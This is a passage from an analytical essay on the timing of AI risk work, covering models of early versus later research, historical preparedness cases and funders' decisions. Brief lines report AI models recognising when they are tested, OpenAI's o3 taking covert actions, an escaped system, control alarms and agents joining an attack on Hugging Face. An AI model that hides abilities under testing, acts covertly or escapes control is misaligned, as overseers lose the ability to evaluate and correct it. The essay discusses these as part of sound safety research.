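| Assumption changed | Value now | Value later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The field only doubles | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Research now has a 15% chance of being relevant | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Returns follow the square root of the field's size | 0.30 | 0.40 |
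| There is a one in three chance that the danger arrives before the later year | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All research adds to one total before a known deadline | 0.06 | 0.18 |

If returns are logarithmic, early research is the better choice only if the field more than triples. The estimated number of full-time workers grew 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025, so waiting would have been slightly better for a researcher facing these odds in 2022. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, which would have favoured spending early.

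The last row of the table matters most. The original calculation divides by the size of the field in the year when the research happens, which is right if returns diminish within each year, as when too many people test the same year's models. But if all research adds to one stock of knowledge that the world needs by a known date, only the final total counts. Early research then gains nothing from being early, and later research is worth more because it is three times as likely to be relevant.

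In reality nobody knows the date, and that brings back part of the advantage. If the danger arrives early, the total will be small and each contribution to it will matter more. Later research will also come too late. Let q be the chance that the danger arrives while the total is still one unit, and otherwise let the total reach five. Then

now: 0.30 × q + 0.06 × (1 − q)
later: 0.18 × (1 − q)

Research now is better if q is above about 29%.

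Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, developed this argument, and Ord added it to his own essay as a major reason to do some direct research early. Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. The value of a little more of either kind is proportional to

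probability of that scenario × relevance of work done now ÷ total work by the time it is needed

He then asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. By their median answers, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on early arrival was about three times as valuable.

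The result reverses if work attracts more work. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, a 1% increase in the work done so far leaves the total permanently 1% higher. With logarithmic returns, that adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so work on early arrival loses its advantage. On the median estimates, work on late arrival is then about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He also warns that his colleagues' estimates varied so much that replacing one person's numbers with another's might change the conclusion.

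A foundation faces a similar choice about how fast to spend its capital. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder that can invest its money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. In the model, research can lose its value as methods change, and influence can become more expensive as others compete for it. The best plan was usually to spend between 5% and 35% of the capital each year, while funders at the time were spending at most 3%. The highest rate applied when AGI was likely by 2030 and hard to make safe.

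With Cook and Corlouer's inputs, a funder that knew it would get a warning shortly before AGI arrived did better to spend more before the warning, rather than save more. But timing often made only a modest difference, as the best plan typically did 5% to 15% better than spending just the returns on the capital. The inputs are guesses, and the model assumes that one funder controls all the money. Cook and Corlouer also acknowledge that the model represents other people's research poorly, which matters more if AGI is far off.

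### Work that future AI could do

People usually estimate how neglected a problem is by counting those who work on it today. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* argues that the estimate should cover all the effort the problem will receive, including future work by AI systems. By this measure, a philosophical puzzle with only three people working on it now may not be neglected, if AI will solve it before anyone needs the answer.

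The correction can be enormous. If people will put 10,000 years of work into a problem, and AI systems will then add the equivalent of 990,000 more, the total is a hundred times as large. With logarithmic returns, another year of human work is worth a hundredth of what it seemed. But that holds only if the AI work comes in time. If there is a 10% chance that it comes too late, the human year is worth

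0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = about 0.11

of the original estimate, eleven times as much as if the AI work were certain to arrive in time. So the value of working on such a problem today comes almost entirely from the possibility that AI will not solve it.

The essay names four features of a problem that would make it a mistake to leave it to AI.

- It has a deadline. Evaluators have to test a model before its release, and better AI that arrives afterwards cannot help with that release.
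- People need the solution before AI reaches a certain level. Developers may have to monitor the written reasoning of human-level systems in order to use them safely, so they cannot wait for those systems to invent the monitoring.
- AI does the task badly, or people have no good reason to trust it. The essay's example is broad strategy about what to work on, though a judgement like that can go out of date within months.
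- Nobody will assign AI to it, because the problem is obscure, unfashionable or taboo, or because solving it would not suit the companies that own the systems.

Trust is a particular problem in safety research because AI systems may produce arguments for their own safety that people cannot check. People therefore have to learn how to check such arguments first.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The paper accepts that people can leave many problems to such a system once they have made it safe. But some problems will arise before it exists, and some solutions are available only beforehand. For example, people may be able to agree on how to share power while nobody knows who will gain it, but agreement would be much harder once somebody has.

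*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that researchers who expect a catastrophe soon should still choose long projects, such as training others or laying foundations, if they believe that no quick project could make the catastrophe less likely. On their view, there will probably be no time to finish a long project, but it helps if they are wrong about the date, whereas a quick project is useless by assumption. The essay's author doesn't hold this pessimistic view, and a reader objected that nobody could justify it because so few people had tried anything.

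### Planning without knowing the date

Ord revisited the question of timing in March 2026 and gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks everyone should be about this uncertain, because well-informed people disagree widely and many of them are very unsure.

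Ord warns officials against picking whichever plausible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also consider no eruption a credible outcome. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because he expects it to last until the changes are already happening, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

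Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society prepare more for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. A book, for instance, needs about five years to have a real effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only 20%. If the book would otherwise do twice as much good as the writer's next best project, it is still the better choice.

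Long projects also have to survive changes in the world. By 2035, different companies could be leading, China's chip industry could no longer depend on imports, and mass unemployment could have transformed public opinion about AI. Ord concludes that people planning for late arrival should rely less on the details of present politics and avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for a decade.

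In 2014 he advised building up the field for a decade and doing more direct research afterwards. That decade is over, and his median date may be little more than another decade away. By his original reasoning, direct research should now get a larger share of the effort, because people can see the danger more clearly and new recruits have less time to do enough work to make recruiting them worthwhile.

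### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to act on AI risk face an evidence dilemma, because acting early risks waste and waiting risks being too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from the first International AI Safety Report that reducing the risk could even be impossible after a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

Which mistake is worse depends largely on whether a warning would come in time. Imagine a safeguard that costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of being needed. If it is needed and in place, it prevents $20 billion of harm. Building it now is worth an expected

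0.10 × 20 − 1 = $1 billion

A government that waits pays only if a warning shows that the safeguard is needed. Let w be the chance that such a warning would leave enough time to build it. Waiting is then worth

0.10 × w × (20 − 1) = $1.9 billion × w

Waiting is better if w is above about 53%. If the safeguard takes five years to build and the warning comes one year ahead, w is zero, so waiting has no value.

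*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers what would happen if AI suddenly replaced office workers. They would need better unemployment insurance and retraining, which take years to legislate and set up. A government that waited until the workers had lost their jobs would be too late to protect them through the worst period. The report also argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so officials need to know about it before the company puts it on sale.

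Warnings may also be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

A developer or government can partly avoid the choice between preparing early and waiting by making an if-then commitment, which sets out what it will do if a test reveals a particular danger. Until then, it pays only for planning and testing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some of these set thresholds of this kind. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that such commitments partly remove the need to predict when a danger will come. But governments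 still have to know, well before a system crosses the threshold, who will respond and with what authority, money and expertise, and the responders need training before they can carry out a task such as containing an escaped system.

Governments can also get better evidence sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends considering public disclosure by companies, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures cost much less than halting development, and they remain useful if the danger turns out to be small. The evidence dilemma is therefore a stronger argument against expensive or irreversible measures than against the research and monitoring that would show whether those measures are needed.

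### Timing within a rapid transition

Timing also matters once AI starts to improve quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. As in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the transition lasts 18 months at full speed, with half the computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

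The company can do more safety research by giving its customers less computing power. This reduces their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. A regulator limits the total service that customers can lose, and the company decides when to use up that allowance.

Safety research builds knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later moment by the same proportion. If S is the stock of knowledge, then

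danger at any moment = danger without that knowledge × e^(−S)

A safety advance made in the first month protects people for the whole period, while one made in the last month protects them only briefly. Early safety research also takes less service away from customers. Computing power doubles every six months and the models keep improving, so 1% of the company's computing power provides much less service at the start than at the end. Safety research should therefore get more computing power relative to customers at the start, and gradually less after that.

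The numbers below come from a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The starting figure of 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Customers lose the same amount of service under every plan except full speed, about two months' worth at the average level.

| Plan | Share of computing power for safety | Catastrophe in the scenario |
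|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through the rise in capability | 51.0% |

If the scenario starts from 25% instead, the last plan reduces the risk to about 14%. Both reductions depend on how productive safety research is. Gan sets this so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and acknowledges that this reading of the AI Futures Project's judgement makes safety research productive. The table shows what would follow from these judgements, so it is not evidence that the research would work.

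Three assumptions in the model help produce the result. First, the regulator values a unit of service equally at every date. In models like Aschenbrenner's, by contrast, people value extra consumption less as they grow richer, so society shifts resources towards safety later. Second, the danger ends after 18 months, so knowledge gained late can prevent little harm. Third, the progress of safety research depends on its share of the company's computing power, not on the amount. The company has eight times as much computing power after 18 months, so a given share produces as much knowledge at the start as at the end but uses an eighth of the computing power. If part of safety research instead benefits from the growing amount, this third reason for starting early can disappear, though the other two remain.

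The order reverses if the productivity of safety research grows fast enough during the period. In Gan's scenario, it would have to grow by more than 5.5% a month, and possibly by much more. That could happen if, for example, researchers can learn little until they have more capable models to study, or if those models are excellent safety researchers themselves.

The main calculation also assumes that knowledge never becomes obsolete, which removes the strongest argument for waiting. Gan relaxes this assumption in a separate exercise, but only for plans that keep the shares constant, so that exercise doesn't show how much starting early would still help if knowledge did become obsolete. The assumption is more plausible over 18 months than over the decades that Ord considered in 2014, and the model is of little use for judging whether anyone should have started that long ago.

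## What past cases of early preparation show

Calculations about when to prepare depend on guesses, such as the chance that early work will still be relevant when the danger arrives. Past cases offer some evidence, since people have prepared for other dangers, occasionally years ahead and against their colleagues' advice. Katja Grace studied two such efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear research secret, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asks whether the features that make AI risk work look unlikely to succeed are in fact rare among efforts that succeeded.

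### Szilard and nuclear secrecy

In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, each could do the same to another atom, and the process might release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934, and in 1936 the British Admiralty agreed to keep the patent secret. He also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) quotes his prediction that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

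Szilard's colleagues had good reasons to ignore him. Nobody knew of an atom that behaved in this way, and nobody discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, until the end of 1938. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says that people in 1934 saw Szilard, perhaps accurately, as a kind of crank. His patent contained the germ of a good idea among several bad ones. Wellerstein thinks Szilard filed it mainly to interest the British authorities, who did not fund the research. The patent cost little, but it achieved little beyond keeping Szilard interested in the subject.

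Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years by 1939, so he saw at once what fission might make possible. He and his friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to a delay. By early April, leading physicists in Britain and a group in Washington had promised to cooperate, Niels Bohr had agreed to go along for Denmark, and the editor of the main American physics journal was helping.

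Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to withhold its fission results. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had proposed, and they feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. A mistaken press report also led them to think the Americans had already revealed the main result. They published their estimate of how many neutrons fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began official research.

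A few days before Szilard's secrecy plan collapsed, a funder who measured its progress by the number of laboratories that had agreed to it would have thought it was going very well. The count was accurate but misleading, because a single laboratory could reveal the secret to everyone.

The Smyth report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, says that publication continued freely for about another year. Szilard kept urging secrecy, and in 1940 he argued that Fermi should not publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks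 that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, is more cautious. It concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. It also finds no sign that the 1939 letter he wrote with Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt caused American work to speed up later. Wellerstein credits that to a 1941 British report, which argued that the United States could build a bomb.

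Whether Szilard reduced the danger also depends on which danger is meant. He may have helped a little to keep Germany from getting the bomb first, but if the danger was that any country would build and use nuclear weapons, he spent part of these years encouraging the United States, which did both. An AI researcher who joins a company because its rivals seem less careful takes a similar risk.

### The Asilomar conference

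In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into live bacteria, but dropped the plan after another scientist objected that it might be dangerous. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. A conference at Asilomar in February 1975 ended the pause and recommended stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made these precautions a condition of funding.

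The pause delayed three types of promising experiment, and the precautions slowed later work. The organisers could see whether scientists obeyed the rules but had no good way to measure how much the rules improved safety. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and the authorities relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated.

The scientists may still have been right to act, since someone can reasonably prepare for a disaster they consider unlikely. Grace finds that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the dangers had been real. Biologists developed weakened bacteria that supposedly could not survive outside a laboratory, but the bacteria were hardier than people believed.

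Even effective precautions might not have been enough. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the rate. If an escape gives people a stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if a single escape destroys civilisation, they delay that by only about a month. The same reasoning applies to the training that made covert actions by OpenAI's o3 much rarer. The improvement is valuable if each covert action does limited damage, but much less so if one could be disastrous and models have millions of chances to take it.

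The conference had useful side effects. Newcomers to the field had been handling microorganisms in ways that shocked experienced scientists, and the new rules forced them to learn basic laboratory safety. The scientists also won public trust and avoided federal regulation, though it is unclear whether the public was better off as a result. But worry about engineered organisms probably distracted people from the use of natural ones as weapons. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* also describes a long-term cost: much of the thinking at the 1975 meeting equated safety with physical containment, which does not suit organisms that people intend to release, such as modified crops.

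Grace compared Asilomar with AI risk work on six features that seemed to make success less likely. She chose them after talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The table shows how they apply to each case.

| Feature | Szilard's patent, 1934 | Asilomar, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is new | Yes | Partly, since dangerous microbes already existed |
| Few respected scientists are concerned | Yes | No, three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes |
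| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The response is useful only against this danger | Mostly | Mostly, except for laboratory safety |
| There is little feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Action starts at least 15 years ahead | Perhaps, though the bomb came after 11 | No, the experiments were imminent |

In 2015 Grace thought the main differences between AI risk and Asilomar were that fewer leading scientists were concerned about AI and the danger was much further off. Both differences have since shrunk. Many prominent AI researchers now call for precautions, and Ord's median date for transformative AI is only twelve years away. Researchers can also test some dangerous behaviour in existing models, which gives them more feedback than Berg's colleagues had.

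Molecular biology was a small field in 1975, and one public agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants. AI companies raise their own money and compete for customers, so no public funder has comparable power over them. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that scientists would also find it harder to reach a voluntary consensus today, partly because competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

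### Asteroids and coronavirus vaccines

Astronomers can measure progress in reducing the risk from asteroids even though a large impact may not occur for millions of years. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe. It reached that target around 2010. Astronomers can estimate how many they have missed, and once they find and track a large asteroid, they can usually rule it out as a threat for the next century.

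Engineers could also test the defence. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened the orbit by about 32 minutes, and NASA's minimum target was 73 seconds. Chevalier estimates that the whole programme cost at most $3 billion.

People can judge whether preparation is working before a disaster happens if they understand well how something they can measure now is linked to that disaster. Astronomers can estimate how many dangerous asteroids they haven't yet found. AI researchers can count the failures they have corrected, but they have no comparable estimate of how many dangerous ones remain. They also have to worry that models that recognise tests will behave differently outside them, a problem astronomers don't have with asteroids.

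Good measurements do not guarantee adequate funding either. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by then.

Research on coronavirus vaccines was harder to evaluate in advance. The SARS epidemic of 2002–2003 killed about 800 people, and interest in a vaccine faded after it ended. Another coronavirus disease, MERS, appeared in 2012. In 2017, researchers working on MERS published a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. They could measure the protein's shape and the antibodies that mice produced. But a funder who asked for a benefit to patients would have seen an unfinished vaccine against a disease with about 2,000 known cases.

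When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine developers applied the same change to the virus's spike protein. Moderna and Pfizer both used the modified spike in their vaccines, and Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

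The US government invested about $337 million in the mRNA vaccines before the pandemic and more than $31 billion after it began (Lalani et al., *BMJ*, 2023). Nobody knows how many months the early work saved. If it accounted for even 100,000 of the 14 million lives saved, it cost about $3,400 per life, less than the $5,000 per life assumed for a good health charity.

That calculation overstates how cost-effective the research was, because it counts only money spent on methods that proved useful. A funder in 2010 could not have known which virus would cause the next pandemic, so a fair figure would include the cost of work on all the others. The case still shows that research can look unproductive for years and then save a great many lives. The closest parallel in AI risk work is studying current models to learn about more dangerous future ones, though a new virus probably resembles known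 viruses more than a future AI system will resemble current models.

### The year 2000 problem and swine flu

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would have misread the year 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew the date in advance and could find faults by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. When the date arrived, there were few serious failures.

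People still disagree about why the year 2000 date change caused few serious computer failures. Engineers who did the repairs point out that they found and fixed real faults, some in systems that handled payments or power. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and Russia, which spent much less, also had few serious failures, as did many small firms that had done almost nothing. If so, it might have been cheaper to repair most systems after they broke. The engineers answer that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that American suppliers had already corrected.

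Both sides may be partly right, because the repairs could have been essential in banks and wasteful in offices. Repairing systems only after they fail works well when the failures are small, separate and quick to fix, but badly when thousands of connected systems fail at once. The danger had a known cause and date, and there were good tests for it, but people still disagreed afterwards about whether the money was well spent. AI risk work has no such date or reliable tests, so a decade without major failures would be even weaker evidence of whether the preparation was justified.

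Preparation itself did harm in the 1976 swine flu programme. Early that year, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had received them by mid-December. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme that month after some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one additional case per 100,000 recipients, or over 400 cases.

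Doctors could test for antibodies and count doses, and the programme was succeeding by those measures, but it was protecting people from a disease they were not going to catch.

The decision to prepare may still have been sensible. If officials thought there was a 2% chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and that vaccination would prevent half of the deaths, the programme would save an expected 1,000 lives. But they could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak before using it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start. Waiting would also have been risky, since flu can spread faster than a country can vaccinate.

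### Why voters neglect prevention

One explanation for neglect is that politicians gain nothing from preventing disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using American county data on natural disasters, federal spending on relief and preparedness, and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes within each county so that permanent differences between places, such as Florida having more hurricanes than Ohio, would not distort the results. They also adjusted for national swings between elections.

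They found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this prevented about $49.4 million of it. One percent of preparedness spending was about $6.7 million, so the saving per dollar was

49.4 ÷ 6.7 = about $7.37

Flood defences and similar projects last longer than one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of damage in total, after allowing for wear and interest.

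The 0.105% is an estimate of tractability. It implies that doubling preparedness spending would prevent about 7% of the damage, not far from the usual assumption of 10%. Healy and Malhotra could estimate it because the United States has many floods and storms every year.

The $15 is an average for past projects, and they warn that the best project the government has not yet funded would probably save somewhat less. The estimate is also rough because it uses the logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar. In a county that spends a dollar per person, a 1% increase in spending raises the amount inside the logarithm by only half a percent, so the saving there would be about half as large, though still far more than the cost.

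Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

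The evidence suggests that voters ignore prevention at least partly for reasons other than being unable to see its benefits. Large preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, and projects that a president started and finished within one term won none either. Even relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers paid for lost crops, and not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters seem to have rewarded money that they received themselves. However, Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether people simply hear more about relief.

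Later research is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that voters want more funding for both preparedness and relief, while legislators are more willing to spend on relief. The earlier and later findings can both be true, since people may support prevention when asked about it but forget it when they vote.

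The study helps in judging whether others have neglected AI risk for bad reasons, which neglectedness alone can't show. Governments underfunded disaster preparedness even though it paid for itself many times over, so their low spending on AI risk is only weak evidence that the work is useless. Nor is it evidence that the work is useful, because politicians gain no votes from prevention whether or not it works. This explanation applies less well to foundations and universities, which don't stand for election.

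### What a handful of cases can prove

The coronavirus research shows that work without a visible payoff isn't always wasted, and the swine flu programme shows that preparation can do harm, but neither shows how common such outcomes are. Ord (2022), writing about lessons from the atomic bomb, compares such a history to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, which can warn of dangers and suggest strategies but isn't a map.

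Whether an early effort becomes famous depends on its outcome, so these cases are a biased sample. Suppose 10 of 100 early efforts succeed. If historians remember 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they will know of 8 successes and 4 or 5 failures, and early preparation will seem to work nearly two thirds of the time instead of 10%. The bias can also run the other way, because prevented disasters attract little notice while the disasters that follow failed efforts can make those efforts famous. If historians remember 10% of the successes and half of the failures, they will know of 1 success and 45 failures, and preparation will seem to work only about 2% of the time.

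A fair test would start from a list of early efforts chosen without regard to how they turned out. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tried to collect suitable cases. In August 2015, Grace's *Introducing research bounties* offered $20 to $100 for each good example of somebody acting to avert a risk at least fifteen years ahead. Submissions needed a one-sentence description and a source showing how early the person had acted. The offer closed in November 2016.

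AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists four cases that fit the six features fairly well. All four concern nuclear weapons, and three are Szilard's: his patent, his secrecy campaign and the letter to Roosevelt. The fourth is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about a war fought with atomic bombs. AI Impacts calls the novel a moderately good example but isn't sure Wells wrote it to reduce the danger.

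The survey assessed only how closely each case resembles AI risk work and left success for later study, so it gives no success rate. Three efforts by one physicist would be a poor basis for one anyway. The list may be short because few people attempt such work, but it may equally be short because most attempts fail and disappear from the record, or because $100 was too little for a thorough historical search. AI Impacts recognises that the explanation matters, since only frequent failure would justify pessimism about AI.

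A better list could begin with sources written before anyone knew the outcome. For example, a historian could take every new technological danger discussed in a leading scientific journal during the 1960s, find out who tried to address it, and follow each effort to the present. This would include false alarms and forgotten, abandoned projects. The historian would still have to judge what would have happened without each effort, and people who lived through the year 2000 problem still disagree about that in their own case.

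## How funders and researchers have decided

Funders have had to decide whether to pay for AI risk work without knowing how often early preparation succeeds. Holden Karnofsky documented his decision in unusual detail. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence of results, and for years he declined to recommend the best-known charity working on AI risk. In 2016 he made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and became Coefficient Giving in 2025.

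### The objections of 2012

In a post published by GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky accepted that AI brought enormous risks and regretted that many people laughed off discussion of them. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, was a good place to donate.

The next year Karnofsky discussed the institute with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI system down if it behaved abnormally. He conceded that nobody could say exactly what such tools were worth, because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his objection. Control researchers now use similar alarms with real models, so the idea was sound. It is less clear that a donor should have paid for it in 2011, since somebody could easily have had the same idea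 ten years later.

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute expected somebody to build an AI far more intelligent than people, which would reshape the world to achieve whatever goal it had. It therefore wanted to find a precise goal that would be good for humanity before anyone built such a system. Karnofsky thought that even if the institute finished a design and 100 brilliant experts approved it, switching the system on would end in disaster more than 90% of the time. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them as they go, and that nobody would have decades to practise on an all-powerful AI. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of research in cryptography, proofs of security often turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition of security.

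Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. A tool such as Google Maps displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the best plan itself. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought a powerful tool could help people so much with safety that earlier theories would no longer matter. Overall, he saw an over 90% chance that the institute's idea of a "Friendly" goal would prove irrelevant or meaningless. He compared some of its work to trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet.

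His other complaints were that the organisation had few impressive endorsements, had no clear measures of its own success, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

Supporters had often told Karnofsky that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too. But he considered reducing existential risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside in a dedicated fund and wait for better organisations.

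Some of these predictions have proved more accurate than others. Companies now build agents deliberately, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Karnofsky was closer to the truth about the theory, because developers shape their systems through training, and nobody has written a formal goal for one and proved it safe.

### Why the experts' silence stopped counting

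In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject had its experts. He thought that if computer scientists ignored the Singularity Institute, they probably had a good reason, and he guessed that it was the distinction between AI tools and AI agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had dropped this assumption because he had come to believe that no academic field covered the risks of advanced AI. He could therefore infer little from the lack of expert support about whether the arguments were good.

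Karnofsky gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular argument for dismissing the risks. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or condemn it. Instead, it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed with it about the central problem. None of the AI researchers Karnofsky saw discussing the book used his argument about tools.

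This was a fair test, because the result went against what he expected. It gave him good reason to think that experts had no decisive argument against the danger being real. But it was not evidence that anyone knew how to reduce the danger, which was the part of the case that had troubled him in his exchange with Tallinn.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was a shallow review, so its staff spent a fixed time on it and did not try to answer every question. They judged the danger highly uncertain but plausible, and concluded that uncertainty combined with such high stakes "favors preparing for potential risks". They had looked for good arguments against preparing and were largely unconvinced by those they found.

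The review's argument from an open letter is weaker than the rest of its reasoning. Many well-known AI researchers had signed the letter, which called for more work on making AI robust and beneficial, but GiveWell was unsure whether they meant to endorse research on loss of control. GiveWell took such an endorsement as a reason to treat the problem more seriously, but it also saw a reason to prepare if they hadn't meant to endorse this research, because they had then probably never examined the question. Since GiveWell would have favored preparation either way, the signatures were weak evidence for it. However, when the people best placed to assess a danger haven't examined it, that can be a good reason to pay someone to do so.

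GiveWell admitted that it was hard to know in advance whether work on AI risk would reduce the danger. The largest risks were probably decades away, so other people might do the most important work later and make early efforts redundant. But some dangers might come sooner, and a mature research field could take many years to build. The work might also help with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

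GiveWell cited the response to a grant programme, run by the Future of Life Institute with $10 million from Elon Musk, as further evidence that progress was possible. The programme received over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. The applications showed that researchers would work on the subject if funded, but they were poor evidence that the research would succeed, since people with weak ideas also apply for grants.

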